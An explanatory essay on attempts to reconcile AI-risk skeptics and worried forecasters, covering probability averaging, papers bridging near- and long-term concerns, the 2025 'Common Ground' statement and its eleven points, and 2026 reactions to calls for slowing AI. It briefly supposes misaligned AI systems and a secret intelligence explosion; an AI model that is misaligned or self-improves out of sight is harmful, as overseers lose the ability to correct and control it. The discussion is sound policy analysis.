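There is no single midpoint between two probabilities. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic ended with a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and the median worried participant with 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which is based on ratios, is about 1.5%. A person who has no idea which group to trust might well bet at 10%, but that figure reflects the person's ignorance and doesn't support a moderate scenario that neither group believes in.

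Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people who mix the two worldviews may contradict themselves, but this is true only of some mixtures. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of slow economic change but rejects their view of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person can do this consistently, since the two arguments have little in common. Drexler's forecast should also be judged on its own evidence, because its position between the two sides does not count for or against it.

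### Papers that tried to reconcile near-term and long-term concerns

Some people questioned whether the two sides needed to agree on a forecast. In 2018 Seth Baum proposed a reconciliation between "presentists", who attend to AI's effects today, and "futurists", who attend to later and more powerful systems. He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI out of intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group, he said, could work together to change the field's norms, make every kind of AI safer and improve policy. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI, since more researchers and officials cared about it than about later systems.

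Futurists who follow that advice give up more than presentists do, at least in public. Also, if people campaign for rules on today's AI mainly to prepare for superintelligence, allies who discover this may feel used.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, called the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake and asked for more attention to the links between them. Work on making current systems reliable and understandable may help with later ones, and the institutions governments create now will shape what governments can do later.

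Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, a researcher might study existing, well-understood surveillance software because its distant effects could be severe, such as entrenching a dictatorship for a century. Separating the questions keeps people who disagree about one from assuming they disagree about all four, though it does not settle any dispute.

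In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that people with different views of AI's future could support the same policies. They drew on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which judges agree on a ruling although they hold different theories of law. One of their examples of such a policy is protecting the public's ability to make informed decisions, which matters whether the threat is today's propaganda or a much more persuasive future machine.

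By 2023 the quarrel had grown worse. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who had compared AI doomsayers with skeptical theists, asked both sides to separate the question of how large a risk is from the political question of which risk gets attention. They warned that the fight could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. The separation is useful, but the risks would still compete for limited budgets and parliamentary time.

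### The joint statement of November 2025

The most serious attempt at agreement between the two rival forecasts is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who works on AI, wrote the first draft after talking with both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, then revised it until all of them accepted it. *Common Ground* lists eleven points. Several use the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

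| | What they share | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology, and automating one part of research leaves other parts as bottlenecks | The *AI 2027* authors think this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
| 2 | Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all | Narayanan and Kapoor think it requires slow learning from the real world; the others think it will more likely than not arrive in that time |
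| 3 | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much a test score says about real work |
| 4 | In 2029 AI may still fail at booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | The *AI 2027* authors expect repairs probably within ten years; the others expect a much longer wait |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important follows soon after |
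| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other forms of control could hold strong AGI |
| 7 | Today's AI should not control critical systems or make important decisions | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8 | Companies should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers | No difference stated |
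| 9 | Governments need their own experts to follow the technology | No difference stated |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No difference stated |
| 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether rapid self-improvement would continue or run into outside limits |

Each of the first two points is conditional, although both look like concessions. The two groups agree on what the world would be like with and without strong AGI, but they still disagree about which world they will live in.

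The statement on tests was accurate and, if anything, cautious. It included even ARC-AGI-3, months before that benchmark was released, and a model scored 100% on it in 2026. Point 4 now looks less accurate. All the authors expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If most of OpenAI's 377 mathematical answers are correct, and if mathematics counts as science, both groups underestimated AI. People who disagree about nearly everything else can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

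Under point 6, people should assume that any AI system might be misaligned. This is the hardest point for Narayanan and Kapoor's readers to accept, because many skeptics regard misaligned AI as science fiction. For the *AI 2027* side, it is harder to concede that AI should spread through the economy, even with the qualification that nobody is recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

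The policy points have had little effect in Washington. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Agreement among forecasters could not remove the obstacle, which was the government's capacity to act.

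### When a shared policy becomes expensive

In that essay they also explain where cooperation ends. Thompson had argued that AI is dangerous enough for governments to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose this in most cases. Nuclear treaties work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, governments would have to control which models anyone could release, then perhaps what researchers could publish.

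They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own security holes, and firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully. They admit that an attacker, unlike a business, does not have to wait for slow adoption. They also accept that a few months' delay can help if defenders use the time.

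Measures such as better-defended hospitals aren't enough for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, because they would not stop a machine that outthinks everyone. Agreement breaks down here because the two sides expect different benefits from the same measure. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The worried participant, who puts the risk at 20%, gains two percentage points of safety, while the skeptic, who puts it at 0.12%, gains 0.012 points. If both consider a catastrophe equally bad, the worried participant should accept drawbacks about 167 times as large. The drawbacks of an audit may be small enough for both. A long halt to AI development could delay medicines and cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars, so it is likely to be acceptable to the worried participant but not to the skeptic.

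People who see almost no risk of catastrophe can still support a burdensome measure for its other benefits. A trade unionist who doubts that AI could kill anyone may want a pause to protect jobs. The Future of Life Institute has tried to build coalitions on this basis. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a March declaration calling for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A person can support all three without having an opinion about superintelligence. But such a coalition may split over a measure that helps some members and hurts others. A pause could protect an office worker's job but delay a treatment that another member is waiting for.

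### What a compromise can hide

The two sides can also agree on the wording of a policy while leaving a disagreement unresolved. *AI 2027* calls for outside auditors because an audit might reveal that an intelligence explosion has begun, while Narayanan and Kapoor value audits as part of ordinary oversight. Both sides can support the same law, but an alarming audit report would reopen their argument about whether to stop AI development.

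Some proposed points of agreement are very general. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two conditions for benefiting from AI: humans must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and a global security system must keep relations between rivals stable enough to make that possible. Pinker and Alexander could both accept these conditions, but they would still disagree about whether a company that trains a more capable model next year threatens anyone's agency.

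Incomplete agreements can still be honest. The joint statement listed its disagreements beside its agreements, so readers could see the extent of both. Stix and Maas likewise wanted the partners to keep their own views. Problems arise when people later cite a shared policy as evidence that the other side has accepted their forecast.

### Whether the 2026 calls to slow down won over skeptics

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace their development, and Altman and Musk agreed. Most critics who had doubted warnings of extinction still doubted them, though several wanted firmer control of the companies.

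B. Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, takes a position between the two sides. In *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026), he said that people would have to make a long series of decisions before any AI could end humanity, and that he did not know how anyone arrived at probabilities of 10% or 15% without describing how it would happen. He said OpenAI could have switched off its computers during the Hugging Face incident but did not want to pay to restart them. He still wanted governments to set legal limits and make clear who is liable. The OpenAI example also weakens his argument, because a company that will not pay for a restart cannot be relied on to intervene in time.

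The Hungarian AI researcher Árpád Rab called talk of AI destroying humanity foolish, according to Infostart's *Csökkenni kezdett a bizalom az AI-ban* (2026). He also thought "slowing down" was the wrong phrase, and asked whether it meant companies would write half as much code in a day. He wanted longer tests involving lawyers, psychologists and economists. A company that had to wait for such tests would release models later, so he and Amodei may disagree less in practice than they appear to.

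The Indian newspaper Business Standard wrote in an editorial that a voluntary slowdown would be desirable, but it suspected the executives of "performative virtue signalling". Pinker still dismissed most doom scenarios that month, and Floridi still opposed slowing AI down.

A clearer sign of movement had come in July, when the economist Daron Acemoglu and his fellow directors of a research centre joined a statement on "transformative AI", according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 people signed it, Görgen reports in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). Acemoglu had long refused to forecast AI's effects beyond ten years. But the statement calls for steering AI to complement human work, which he had wanted for years, and does not call for a slowdown. These few cases cannot show how skeptics in general reacted, but they suggest that the incidents of 2026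 changed opinions about AI companies more than opinions about superintelligence.

### Fairer ways to disagree

A better procedure is to publish an opponent's reply where each side's own readers will see it, without requiring either side to change its forecast. The edited volume *Singularity Hypotheses* took this approach. Eden recounts that he and his colleagues organised conference sessions in 2009 and 2010, but found afterwards that a proper debate on the merits had not taken place. In 2010 they invited experts with opposing views to contribute essays, then asked known critics for a short rebuttal to each one. Three parts of the book covered the intelligence explosion, the risks of superintelligence and human enhancement, and a fourth was given to critics of the singularity.

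Each side rebutted the other. Kurzweil's reply came directly after Modis's chapter; if the two had appeared in separate books, most readers would have seen only one. But each exchange ended with the rebuttal, and nobody had to say afterwards which points they now accepted. Eden also notes that none of the speakers at the conference sessions had argued for ignoring the risks of AI, so the most dismissive skeptics may have been missing from the start.

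Carlini's method went further by requiring people to keep revising one text until their opponents would sign it too. The method grew partly out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Without such disagreements, waiting a year or two for events to decide between the forecasts might achieve little.

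Written exchanges between the same camps had gone worse. When Alexander published a long response to the normal technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer it point by point because they thought he had misidentified the main disagreements. For instance, they had predicted that AI would not forecast elections much better than trained teams of people. Alexander replied that evolution had not perfected human brains for forecasting. They said their prediction was about people equipped with computers and good data, and depended little on the brain's own abilities. They prefer moderated conversations because speakers can immediately ask what the other person means, and both can edit the transcript before publication. They had held eight to ten of these conversations in about a year.

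The two groups are also trying to agree on measurements that would distinguish between their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable of changing a particular line of work. They say in advance that such a capability may be necessary but not sufficient for large effects. This is consistent with their theory, but it means a high score alone could not refute them. They would also need to say how soon the effects should follow. Agreeing on measurements may still not settle the dispute, since both sides already look at the same data on AI use and disagree about whether it is spreading quickly. One side calls ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months unprecedented, while the other points out that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million,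 a pace they consider ordinary.
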